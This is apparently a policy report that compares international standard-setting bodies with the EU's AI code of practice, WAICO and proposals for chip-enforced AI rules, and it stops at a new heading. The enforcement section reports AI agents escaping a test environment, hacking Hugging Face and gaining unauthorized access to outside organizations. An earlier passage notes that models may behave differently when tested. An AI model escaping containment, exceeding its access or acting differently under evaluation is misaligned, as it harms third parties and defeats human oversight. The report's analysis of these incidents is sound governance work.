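The Commission met in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026, with about 600 delegates from 119 countries and the EU. It adopted all the new and revised standards before it, on subjects from vanilla to salmonella in chicken (Tomorrow's Food and Feed, *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*). Several members recorded reservations, including on drug residues. Most of Codex's work is still of this kind, and growth drugs are an exception.

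The most disputed proposal came from the EU, which wanted principles for assessing the risks of new foods and production methods. The Commission did not approve it, but set up a working group led by the EU, with the United States among the co-chairs, to report to the next session in 2027.

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026 (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *The United States has officially left WHO*). It can stay in Codex because members need to belong to only one of its two parent organizations. A February notice in the Federal Register still described the country as a Codex member, and the veterinary drug committee met in Minneapolis that spring. Fortin, in *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means*, had warned that American scientists might lose their place on the joint expert committees and that the EU, Russia and China would gain influence. If American scientists lost their place,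 American exporters would have to rely on assessments made without them.

The United States has also opposed new standards. In June 2026 it and Mexico led the opposition to a proposal on alcohol labels, according to Daily Intake's *CCFL Rejects Proposed Standards for Alcohol Labels* (2026). The proposal recommended that labels list the alcohol content and warn of the risks of cancer and of drinking during pregnancy. The standard would have helped countries defend warning labels against trade complaints, so alcohol exporters stood to gain from its defeat.

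### Meat samples and AI models

A laboratory can measure the ractopamine in a piece of pork and compare it with the limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram. Another laboratory can repeat the test on the same sample, and neither needs to trust the farmer. Governments that disagree about the drug can therefore still agree on whether a shipment contains it.

An AI model has nothing equivalent to a residue that a laboratory can measure. Testers can ask it to perform dangerous tasks, but the result depends on how they phrase the request, what tools they give it and how long they keep trying. A user may later add tools or train the model further, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An expert committee for AI could recommend a limit on dangerous abilities, but two competent laboratories might disagree about whether a model stayed within it.

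Refusing a standard is also much less dangerous in the food trade than in AI. When the EU refused to accept hormone-treated beef, exporters lost sales, and governments could settle the dispute with quotas. If a country refuses a safety rule for powerful AI, people in other countries may be harmed, and no quota would make up for a large harm. A system that lets rich members pay to stay outside the rules would be a poor model for preventing a catastrophe.

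The SPS Agreement also mainly targets rules that are too strict, since those are the ones that block trade. Victor found no WTO dispute over a food safety rule that was weaker than the international standard. The main worry about AI, however, is that some countries will regulate too little. If governments copied Article 3 into an AI agreement, a weak international standard could expose stricter countries to trade complaints and do nothing about lax ones. Governments could avoid this by treating the standard as a minimum and letting any country exceed it without justifying the decision. Exporters of AI services would probably object, for much the same reasons as meat exporters.

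## Expert-written AI rules and the AI bodies proposed or founded so far

No international body yet writes technical rules on AI that states have to follow. The closest case is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind chatbots. Independent experts wrote the code in 2024 and 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must follow the law behind it, and since August 2026 EU officials have been able to fine developers that break that law.

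### What the code adds to the law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change. Under Article 55, the developer must assess and reduce the risks, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), secure it against attackers and report serious incidents. The European Commission (2024) explained these duties when it invited people to help with the code.

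The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. Article 56 leaves such details to a code and requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to help others write it. The Commission could have imposed its own common rules if an adequate code had not been ready by August 2025, so companies had a reason to take part.

A developer that signs the code can follow it to show that it obeys the Act, and the European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign has to prove compliance in some other way. Similarly, governments may depart from a Codex food standard, but at the WTO they must make their own scientific case for doing so.

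### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office called for participants in July 2024 and chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission. They came from AI companies, other businesses, universities and civil society. A separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions.

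The participants split into four working groups. According to the European Commission, they could comment in each round at a meeting or in writing within two weeks. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024) and a third in March 2025. The Commission had expected the final version in April, but it came out in July.

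The chairs decided which comments to accept, and participants did not vote on the text. This made the process quick but gave the AI Office some influence, because it had picked the chairs. The Commission and member states then had to endorse the code before signatories could rely on it.

The European standards bodies have been much slower, and the wait for their standards has delayed part of the AI Act. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organizations, for technical standards on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. They need broad agreement among national delegations, and they missed their first deadline in 2025. That November the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the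 EU AI Office Actually Have?* The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The finished standards will carry more legal weight than the code, because the Act presumes that a company following them complies with the requirements they cover.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last contains ten commitments and is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

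A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will manage risk. For each model it must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. When it releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report on its reasoning. Other commitments cover computer security, responsibility within the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

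Each signatory to the code sets its own acceptable levels of risk but must justify them. Under Basel II, banks estimated their own risks, but the Basel Committee fixed the formula that turned those estimates into capital requirements. The code lets developers both estimate the risk and set the acceptable level, so the experts who wrote it did not settle the most important technical parameters.

They had an understandable reason, since nobody had a reliable measure of dangerous abilities in 2025 and a threshold set then could have been useless a year later. A code that regulates how companies reason about risk will probably last longer than one full of thresholds, but it depends more on officials who can judge whether that reasoning is sound.

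### The complaint about privileged access

During the drafting, the AI Office held separate workshops where model developers could talk to the chairs. In spring 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these workshops had given large companies privileged access and weakened the code.

The European Commission had partly anticipated the objection. It held the workshops under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not say who said it, and promised to send summary minutes to everyone in the process. By the third draft, the Commission said it was also offering workshops to member states' representatives and that the chairs planned to invite civil society groups.

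These measures made access more equal, but they do not help much in judging influence, because the anonymous minutes do not show which company asked for what. The drafts give only a rough idea of who had influence. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The chairs may have given in to the industry, or they may have merged overlapping commitments without demanding less.

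The chairs had good reason to meet the developers, who knew best how their models worked and which tests were practical. If the AI Office had published each company's written comments, outsiders could have compared them with the changes between drafts. As with Basel II, the companies clearly had access, but the evidence that they used it to weaken the rules is less conclusive.

### Which companies signed

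Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, Anthropic among them.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Euronews reported that Meta thought the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe's whole approach to AI was mistaken. The big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not among the signatories either.

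This opt-out is narrower than the ones at ICAO or Codex, because a company that rejects the code is still subject to the Act if it offers its models in the EU. But the EU has the least detailed commitments from the companies that stayed out, and several of them have released models that anyone can download. Mistakes with these models would be among the hardest to correct, because the safeguards are easy to remove and the developer can't take the copies back.

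### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's team is small for this job. McNeil (2026) reported that it had 38 people, and the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030.

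They had serious cases to examine from the start. That summer an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give to outside testers and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does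 not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it.

In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

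Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to penalize a company for an accident with an unreleased model, however much damage it does. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, which commits them to managing risk during development too, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. The Commission's better argument is probably that both companies already sell advanced models in the EU and must keep those secure.

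In an open letter, Pour Demain and two other groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. (Uuk's newsletter, which summarized the letter, comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.) The groups seem right about the need for checks, because a recall power has little effect if officials learn that a model is dangerous only when its developer tells them.

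### What governments have set up between them

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organization a year earlier and will host it. The other founders include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The United States, Britain and France are not among the founders, so China is the only leading developer of AI in the organization.

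*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, summarizes the agreement. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) aims to promote cooperation and help make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The reports of the signing do not mention any authority to set binding standards, inspect companies or penalize members, and they do not specify who would draft technical rules. Governments would probably have drawn attention to such powers if they had granted them, so WAICO looks more like a forum than a regulator for now.

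A different group, made up of more than 20 states and the EU, signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway during the UN General Assembly in September. It calls for binding international oversight of the most advanced models by governments instead of self-regulation by companies, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). The declaration does not create that oversight.

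Singapore signed too, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves most detailed obligations for later. The ozone treaties began this way in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on chemicals two years later. This approach could let states join before they agree on any thresholds, but it postpones the hardest negotiations.

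Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, and cited the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as examples. At the ITU, study groups of government and company specialists write recommendations that states are free to ignore, while the IAEA conducts inspections under binding agreements. He did not say in the speech which of them an AI institution should resemble.

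Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarized. The EU had failed to persuade President Trump, but hoped he would have less influence after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected talks with Congress to take time.

### A body that certifies countries

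Researchers have published more detailed plans than governments have. The literature review *International AI Institutions* counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions. It leaves many questions for future research, including whether such bodies should decide by consensus or majority and how they should update their mandates.

One of the most developed plans comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities. National regulators would deal with the companies, partly because governments fear that foreign inspectors would steal secrets. The organization would check whether each country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. It could also monitor companies directly for states that lacked the staff and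 asked for help. Military AI would stay outside the system. (Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft.)

As an example of what the standards might require, the paper describes three kinds of licence.

| Who needs a licence | Example threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Projects to build or release an advanced model | 10²⁴ calculations in training | Submit plans in advance and have the model evaluated |
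| Companies that train such models | An unspecified amount of computation | Show good security and a record of following the rules |
| Data centres | 1,000 advanced chips | Account for chips, refuse unlicensed customers and report the training of advanced models |

A rough calculation shows how much these thresholds matter. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, a data centre with 1,000 chips would reach the training threshold of 10²⁴ calculations in 29 days. A data centre with 900 chips would take 32 days, but would fall below the threshold for data centres. The developer would still need a licence, but the data centre would not have to report a developer that trained the model without one. If the training threshold were 10²⁵, as in the EU's AI Act, the larger data centre would need more than nine months to train a model that crossed it.

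Countries would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. The proposal would make imposing these restrictions a condition of certification. A government that failed to impose them on a friendly country would risk its own certificate, so enforcement would not depend on countries volunteering to punish violators.

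This is a clever answer to a common weakness of treaties, but it works only while the largest markets take part. The paper acknowledges that if a few of them left, others might follow until the stricter version of the agreement collapsed, and that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. The United States and China could resist the pressure more easily than countries with few chips of their own.

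Trager and colleagues only outline who would write the technical rules. The organization would develop standards with national regulators, and its board would include technical experts, civil society, and states with and without advanced AI industries. After a global summit, governments would agree on the organization's structure, including its process for creating standards. This should take no more than six months. Trager and colleagues say the computing threshold would need adjusting as algorithms improve, but not who would adjust it or whether a country could object. The AI Act, by contrast, gives that task to the Commission.

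The pool of experts for such a body is small. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the paper's authors, chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU on the AI Act. He also co-led a report, written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, that favours a framework centred on the UN (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*). Such overlap could help rival blocs write compatible rules, but it would also make it harder to find qualified reviewers who had no part in writing them.

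### A design on the nuclear model

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, published a design for WAICO in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) eight days after the signing in Shanghai. It describes what the organization should become rather than what the 29 governments agreed to.

The design borrows its legal structure from the IAEA, where a treaty gives inspectors their authority, without addressing whether AI resembles nuclear technology. States would first sign a framework convention, then add protocols with stricter obligations as they reached agreement. The organization could set binding standards for high-risk uses of civilian AI, including standards for safety testing, and would monitor compliance. One protocol would create a facility to evaluate advanced models, and another would create a consortium to share computing power. Richer members would pay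 into a fund to help poorer ones obtain the technology, which would give countries without an AI industry a reason to join.

In Jianyun Huang's proposal, standing committees of AI safety specialists would do the technical work. Their output would carry "enforcement weight" because it would sit within a binding treaty. An advisory council would give AI developers, affected communities and governments an equal voice.

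The plan attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO's aviation standards to states' duty to report any differences from them, which it says created a culture of compliance. But that reporting was poor when ICAO reviewed it in 2013, and the risk of losing access to foreign airports is a more obvious reason to comply. An AI organization that copied only the duty to report would probably get less compliance than the plan assumes.

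The design also leaves out who would appoint the specialists, whether a member could opt out of a standard, and how a committee's draft would become binding. If the governing council had to approve every standard, the specialists would be advisers, as they are under the Montreal Protocol. If standards took effect unless the council stopped them, the specialists would have more power than at any of the bodies from which the design borrows. States would want to know which rule applied before they signed.

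## What comparative studies find about delegation, capture and acceptance

Studies comparing many international organizations show fairly clearly that the powers delegated to an organization on paper are a poor guide to how freely it works. There is less evidence on capture and on states' acceptance of rules, and much of it comes from bodies that have already lasted for decades.

### Independence on paper and in practice

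Lall's 2017 article *Beyond Institutional Design* compares 53 international organizations to find out why some perform much better than others. (Lall also wrote the account of bank lobbying in Basel that stressed early access.) Most of the organizations work in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid. The article measures performance with ratings by five donor governments: Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. They judged, among other things, whether an organization achieved its goals and spent money well. Their ratings largely agreed with one another and with surveys that covered developing countries, so each government probably did not simply praise the organizations that served its interests.

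Lall then surveyed all 53 organizations about how they worked in practice. The survey asked whether staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda for meetings, and whether member states decided by majority or unanimously. Financial accounts showed how much money came from sources other than states. Lall combined this information into a score for independence in practice, then scored the same features according to each organization's written rules.

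Scores for independence on paper and in practice differed in almost four fifths of the organizations. Independence in practice predicted better performance in five of six statistical tests, while independence on paper did not predict it in any. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, repeated the exercise with 54 institutions and more years of ratings, and found essentially no correlation between the two scores. An institution one standard deviation more independent in practice would be expected to rise from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile, compared with the 52nd for the same difference on paper.

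Voting accounts for part of the gap. Almost half of the institutions had at least one governing body that could decide by majority but worked by consensus in practice. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also work by consensus and have never used their double-majority vote.

Lall argues that governments' incentives change once an organization exists. They create it to pursue a shared goal, but each is later tempted to use it for national purposes. Staff who can resist this pressure are more likely to achieve the original goal.

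Good performance might also earn an organization more independence. Lall tried to rule this out by using only the differences in independence that could be predicted from the technical difficulty of the organizations' work. The finding held up, but the method assumes that technical difficulty does not directly affect performance, and Lall acknowledges that the data cannot confirm this.

### The view that states keep control

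Sceptics of delegation point out that states still control budgets, appointments and votes. Lall's own account of the FAO, one of Codex's two parent organizations, offers supporting evidence. The FAO's constitution tells its director-general to propose policies and draft the budget, but in practice committees of government delegates propose the main policies, and states provide most of the money. In 1946 the big Western food producers blocked a staff plan for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. From 1980 rich members delayed or withheld their contributions and occasionally threatened to leave.

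The World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid, has similar written rules and also gets most of its money from states. But its staff prepare the plans and the budget, and the governments on its board mostly approve them. During the Cold War, the staff got projects in Cuba and Vietnam approved despite informal opposition from the United States, historically the largest donor. Funding an organization therefore does not always give states control over it.

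Officials also have some influence over which organizations exist. Johnson (2014) found that staff of existing international organizations helped design about two thirds of today's intergovernmental organizations. Governments negotiating an AI body can expect officials from existing agencies to bring drafts.

Scholars also disagree about whether states should keep control. Some argue that officials left to themselves will enlarge their budgets or treat their own procedures as the goal. Lall answers that officials who want more money usually have to show results. This argument is persuasive for an agency that delivers food, since donors can count the people it fed, but less so for a committee that sets safety thresholds, because donors may not know for years whether a threshold was any good.

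### How far the finding applies to rule-writing

The 54 institutions in the 2023 study do not include the IAEA, ICAO, the Basel Committee or the Codex Commission. The closest matches are the WTO, Codex's parent organizations, and the fund that pays for compliance with the Montreal Protocol. The donors also had their own priorities. Britain's 2011 assessment, for example, gave institutions credit for focusing on poor countries, which is weak evidence of whether a committee writes good rules.

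The two studies also have conflicting implications for how independent an AI body that wrote technical rules would be. In the 2017 article, organizations with highly technical work had more independence because governments found it harder to second-guess the staff. In the book, institutions that help states reach agreements or monitor their compliance tended to have less independence, which Lall attributes to how easily governments can watch such work. The AI body would do both kinds of work, and the studies do not indicate which effect would be stronger.

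Another difficulty is that Lall measures the independence of permanent staff, while outside experts do much of the technical work at ICAO, the Montreal Protocol and Codex. These experts can be free of governments but still depend on an employer in the industry. Lall's index counts money from non-state sources as a sign of independence, and Lall recommends alliances with outside groups, including businesses, to protect against state interference. That may be good advice for a vaccine programme, but an AI regulator that took a large share of its budget from AI companies would score well on the index even though few people would call it independent.

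The general lesson probably still carries over. Someone who read only the founding documents would misjudge both the IAEA's secretariat, which changed how it planned inspections without any change in its formal powers, and the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, which has strong guarantees of independence but works on questions that governments negotiate.

### What it takes to prevent capture

Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when a regulation does the public more harm than good, and weak when the regulation still helps but less than it could have. They think most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. ICAO's carbon dioxide standard shows weak capture at most, since it does stop production of the least efficient aircraft. Basel II is harder to classify because it may have been worse than Basel I for the banks that used their own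 models, but still better than no common standard.

Mattli and Woods (2009), in *The Politics of Global Regulation*, try to explain when capture happens. They consider global regulation especially vulnerable to capture by powerful firms. Porter (2011), in *Third time lucky or out after three strikes?*, summarizes their conditions for avoiding it. The rule-writing process has to be open, fair and accessible. There must also be demand from outside the industry, which requires information about the harm capture does, organized groups that will side with the public, and ideas around which a coalition can form. Open procedures alone are not enough, because the industry may be the only group that uses them.

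Bank regulation fits this account quite well. The Basel Committee consulted on Basel II, but few people outside finance cared about risk weights before 2007. The financial crisis showed how much damage weak rules could do, and the Committee then raised capital requirements and limited the banks' models. As memories of the crisis faded, American regulators became more willing to reduce requirements. Mattli and Woods would predict this timing, but regulators also learn from a crisis, and that could have produced much the same sequence.

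In aviation safety, expert panels draft the rules with little public involvement, yet the results have been good. Open procedures therefore seem less important where an industry suffers from its own failures. Environmental groups had observer status in the work on aviation's carbon dioxide standard, but the limit was still weak.

The account also barely covers governments that want weak rules themselves. The United States bargained for its own methyl bromide exemption, and countries with aircraft industries had their own reasons to prefer a cautious carbon dioxide limit. More transparency would have helped outsiders see this, but it might not have changed the result, since a government can pursue such a policy openly and be popular for it at home.

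At Codex, most of the organized opposition to the drug makers came from other governments, because consumer groups could rarely afford to attend. Powerful importers such as the EU and China can thus provide some of the opposition to industry that Mattli and Woods expect from public-interest groups. But these governments also protect their own farmers, so they help the public only when its interests match their own.

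Porter suggests another test: whether a rule is hard on the industry and, if so, whether the industry manages to reverse it. In 2011 Porter judged that Basel III served the public interest on balance. The result looks less favourable now, because American regulators have replaced a plan that would have raised capital requirements with one that would lower them. A study limited to meetings in Basel would miss that reversal, which happened in Washington.

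### Who gains influence in private standard-setting

Companies and professional bodies also write many global standards without governments voting on them. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarizes Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's study of three of the organizations involved. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes rules for companies' financial reports, while the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) together produce 85 percent of international product standards. These bodies keep few public records, so Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews.

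They found that a country's economic power did not determine its influence. Its firms did well if they learned early what was on the agenda and then took a common position. American institutions are good at helping firms do this in finance but poor at it for manufactured goods, and the reverse is true in Europe, so American interests tend to prevail in accounting standards and European interests in product standards.

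The survey is large, but its central comparison rests on only two regions and two fields. Many other differences between American and European industry could produce the same pattern. It is also unclear how well the result applies where governments vote. Goldbach found that latecomers to the Basel II talks could still succeed through their own regulators. An industry that misses the drafting stage of a purely private standard has no later government vote to influence.

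This bears on AI because governments may leave the details of their rules to such organizations. The EU, for example, has asked its standards bodies to write the details for high-risk systems. If Büthe and Mattli are right, a country that wants influence over those details should organize its companies and researchers before drafting begins. Their findings do not show that the best-organized country would produce the safest standard.

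### Do opt-outs weaken a regime?

The drawback of opt-outs is that the states whose behaviour matters most may use them, but states may also agree to stricter rules if they know they can refuse a particular one.

Suppose 100 countries emit equal amounts of a pollutant. Eighty would accept a cut of 50 percent, and the other 20 would accept no more than 10 percent. If everyone must agree, the rule can require only a 10 percent cut. With an opt-out, the 80 can adopt the 50 percent cut, and total emissions fall by 40 percent even if the other 20 do nothing.

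If the 20 reluctant countries instead produce 90 percent of the pollution, the stricter rule covers only the remaining 10 percent, and total emissions fall by 5 percent. The weak rule without an opt-out would have cut emissions by twice as much. Advanced AI is closer to this second situation because so few countries develop it. An opt-out would still make sense if the reluctant countries would otherwise reject even the weak rule, or if they joined with the opt-out at first and accepted more later.

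Opt-outs can make rules easier to adopt, but they also let states avoid them. Members of the Stockholm Convention might not have added so many chemicals to its list if every addition had bound everyone, but large countries have stayed outside many of the additions. At ICAO, the right to file a difference has probably helped to keep governments from using their collective veto. Bélanger and Morin find that treaties among unequal members protect consent more strongly, which makes the effect of opt-outs harder to judge. If states ask for opt-outs mainly where they expect conflict, treaties with opt-outs will tend to have more trouble even if the opt-outs help.

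### Peer review and market access

Most countries outside the Basel Committee adopted its first standard, although they had no say in it. Porter attributes this to market pressure, which favoured banks with enough capital, and to peer pressure through regional groups of supervisors. Since both operated at once, we cannot tell from the standard's spread how much either would have achieved alone.

Porter also predicted that national banking rules would become more alike after the financial crisis, whereas Eric Helleiner and Stefano Pagliari expected them to diverge. One of Porter's reasons was that regulators' ideas get built into computer systems and procedure manuals, which are hard for any single country to abandon. Fifteen years later, most members have enacted the last part of Basel III, which supports the prediction. But the United States has not, and Britain and the EU have delayed parts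 of their own rules in response. A standard can evidently spread widely and still be vulnerable when one very large market does not adopt it.

Peer review seems to work best when somebody outside the organization acts on the result. The Basel Committee's poor grade for the EU carried no penalty, and the EU kept its derivatives exemption. By contrast, banks treat clients from a country differently when the Financial Action Task Force lists it, and governments can keep out airlines from countries with poor oversight. Even in these cases, it is hard to tell whether outside pressure raised standards, because the countries that most need foreign capital or air links would have had reasons to raise them anyway. A country may also pass a law to satisfy reviewers and then not enforce it.

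### The bodies side by side

The table compares the five international bodies with the EU code. The last column gives the best evidence for and against capture.

| Body | Who drafts | Who decides | Legal effect | Means of refusal | Best evidence on capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Secretariat and expert advisers; states negotiated the model safeguards agreement | Board of 35 states for the main rules | Binding through each state's agreement | Decline the Additional Protocol | Cost helped keep the plutonium threshold high; industry's role unproven |
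| ICAO | Expert panels | Council of elected member states, by two thirds | Comply or report a difference; how far this binds is disputed | File a difference; a majority of members can block a standard | Carbon dioxide limit demanded little; governments may have wanted this too |
| Basel Committee | Specialists from central banks and supervisors | Governors and heads of supervision, by consensus | None until a country enacts the standard | Delay it, change it or leave it out of national law | Banks' models understated risk; effect of lobbying disputed |
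| Montreal Protocol | Panels assess; governments propose the rules | The parties, in practice by consensus | Adjustments bind all parties; amendments bind those that ratify | Decline an amendment; leave the treaty to escape an adjustment | Large American exemption, won by a government |
| Codex | Scientists recommend limits; government committees prepare standards | Commission, by consensus or majority | Voluntary, but counts in trade disputes | Set a different national rule and be ready to defend it | Wide industry access; no sign that it loosened the ractopamine limits |
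| EU code | Independent chairs, after consultation | Chairs settled the text; Commission and member states endorsed it | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show they obey the AI Act | A company can decline to sign but must still obey the Act | Separate workshops for developers; effect on the text unproven |

Governments keep the final decision on the main rules at all five international bodies, however much freedom the experts have. States have only given up the right to refuse changes within limits they had already accepted. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol applies to chemicals a party has already agreed to control, and the IAEA's modified Code 3.1 changed a reporting deadline under an existing agreement. None of the bodies can impose rules on an entirely new subject on a state that does not want them.

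Industry also has access almost everywhere, but outsiders can seldom trace a weak rule to a company's lobbying.

### The trouble with studying survivors

All five international bodies have operated for more than 30 years. The table leaves out organizations that failed early or that governments never managed to found. The world food reserve that governments blocked in 1946 might be as informative about delegation as the organizations that exist.

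All five bodies give states some way to refuse their rules, but this doesn't by itself show that a body needs one to last. If 90 percent of all such bodies ever attempted had offered a way to refuse, five chosen at random would all have it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), even if it did nothing for their survival. If only half had offered it, the chance would be about 3 percent, and the pattern would be much harder to attribute to chance. Researchers would have to count the failed bodies as well to know which share is closer to the truth.

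Lall's larger sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The donors rated organizations that were already operating, and Lall notes that big, prominent ones are probably overrepresented. Bélanger and Morin's collection of 691 environmental treaties is better in this respect, because it includes many that nobody ever amended. But it still leaves out negotiations that collapsed before producing a treaty.

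Five surviving cases can still show what is possible, but not how often a similar attempt would succeed. For example, adjustments to the Montreal Protocol show that nearly 200 states can agree in advance to be bound by later changes.

Comparisons within a single body are often more informative because they hold constant much of what differs between organizations. The German study of Basel II compared loans at the same bank under two sets of rules, and the Montreal Protocol has used both adjustments and amendments with largely the same members. Such comparisons are the best evidence available on how a particular procedure works, but a procedure that suits bankers or chemical regulators may still fail among governments that trust each other less.

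## What changes when AI systems enforce the rules

All five international bodies leave states some discretion after a rule has passed. A state can delay applying the rule, report that its own practice differs, interpret a vague phrase in its own favour or tell its inspectors to be lenient. A self-enforcing rule removes most of this discretion because a machine applies the text as written. States may therefore reject a self-enforcing rule that they would have accepted from the same experts if they could enforce it themselves.

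### What slack does for existing rules

After flight MH370 disappeared, ICAO first wanted airlines to report aircraft positions every 15 minutes by November 2016. Airlines doubted they could meet that date, and ICAO moved it to November 2018, according to Aviation Week's *Hold steady on tracking deadline warns IATA as technology develops*. ICAO later delayed the stricter standard on distress signals by four years. A start date is part of an ICAO standard, so changing it requires another amendment, as the United States and Thailand noted in a 2022 paper to ICAO. Governments went through that procedure because the equipment was not ready.

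A self-enforcing version of the distress standard would have grounded every new airliner without the equipment from 1 January 2021, even if the manufacturer could not yet supply it. To avoid this, governments would have had to foresee the problem or change the rule in time.

Slack in the rules also lets governments agree before they have settled every detail. For example, the IAEA's model agreement left experts to define a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. An AI system cannot start enforcing a rule like that until someone has set the number.

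### What the hardware proposals would do

The most detailed plans for self-enforcing AI rules would build the rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes a security processor attached to each advanced AI chip. The processor could block computations that the rules forbid. For example, it might prevent the chips from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed specified safety checks. States could instead use the processor only to prove what a chip had done, and punish violations by ordinary means.

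Other plans differ mainly in how much they would control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that combines built-in limits on computation with licences, a chip registry and export controls. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes checks in the hardware, overseen by a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's, so that countries with few chips can keep using models that anyone may download.

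*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips whose rules an international authority could change remotely. In a stricter variant, a regulator would approve each computing job. According to the paper, such hardware would probably take several years to develop, or perhaps only a couple of years if the security processor sits beside the AI chip.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would accept a new rule only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, had authorized it. Different kinds of change could require authorization from different stakeholders. An update could also alter the conditions for accepting later updates, so states would need to protect the power to change those conditions at least as carefully as the rules themselves.

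### Disputes move into the drafting

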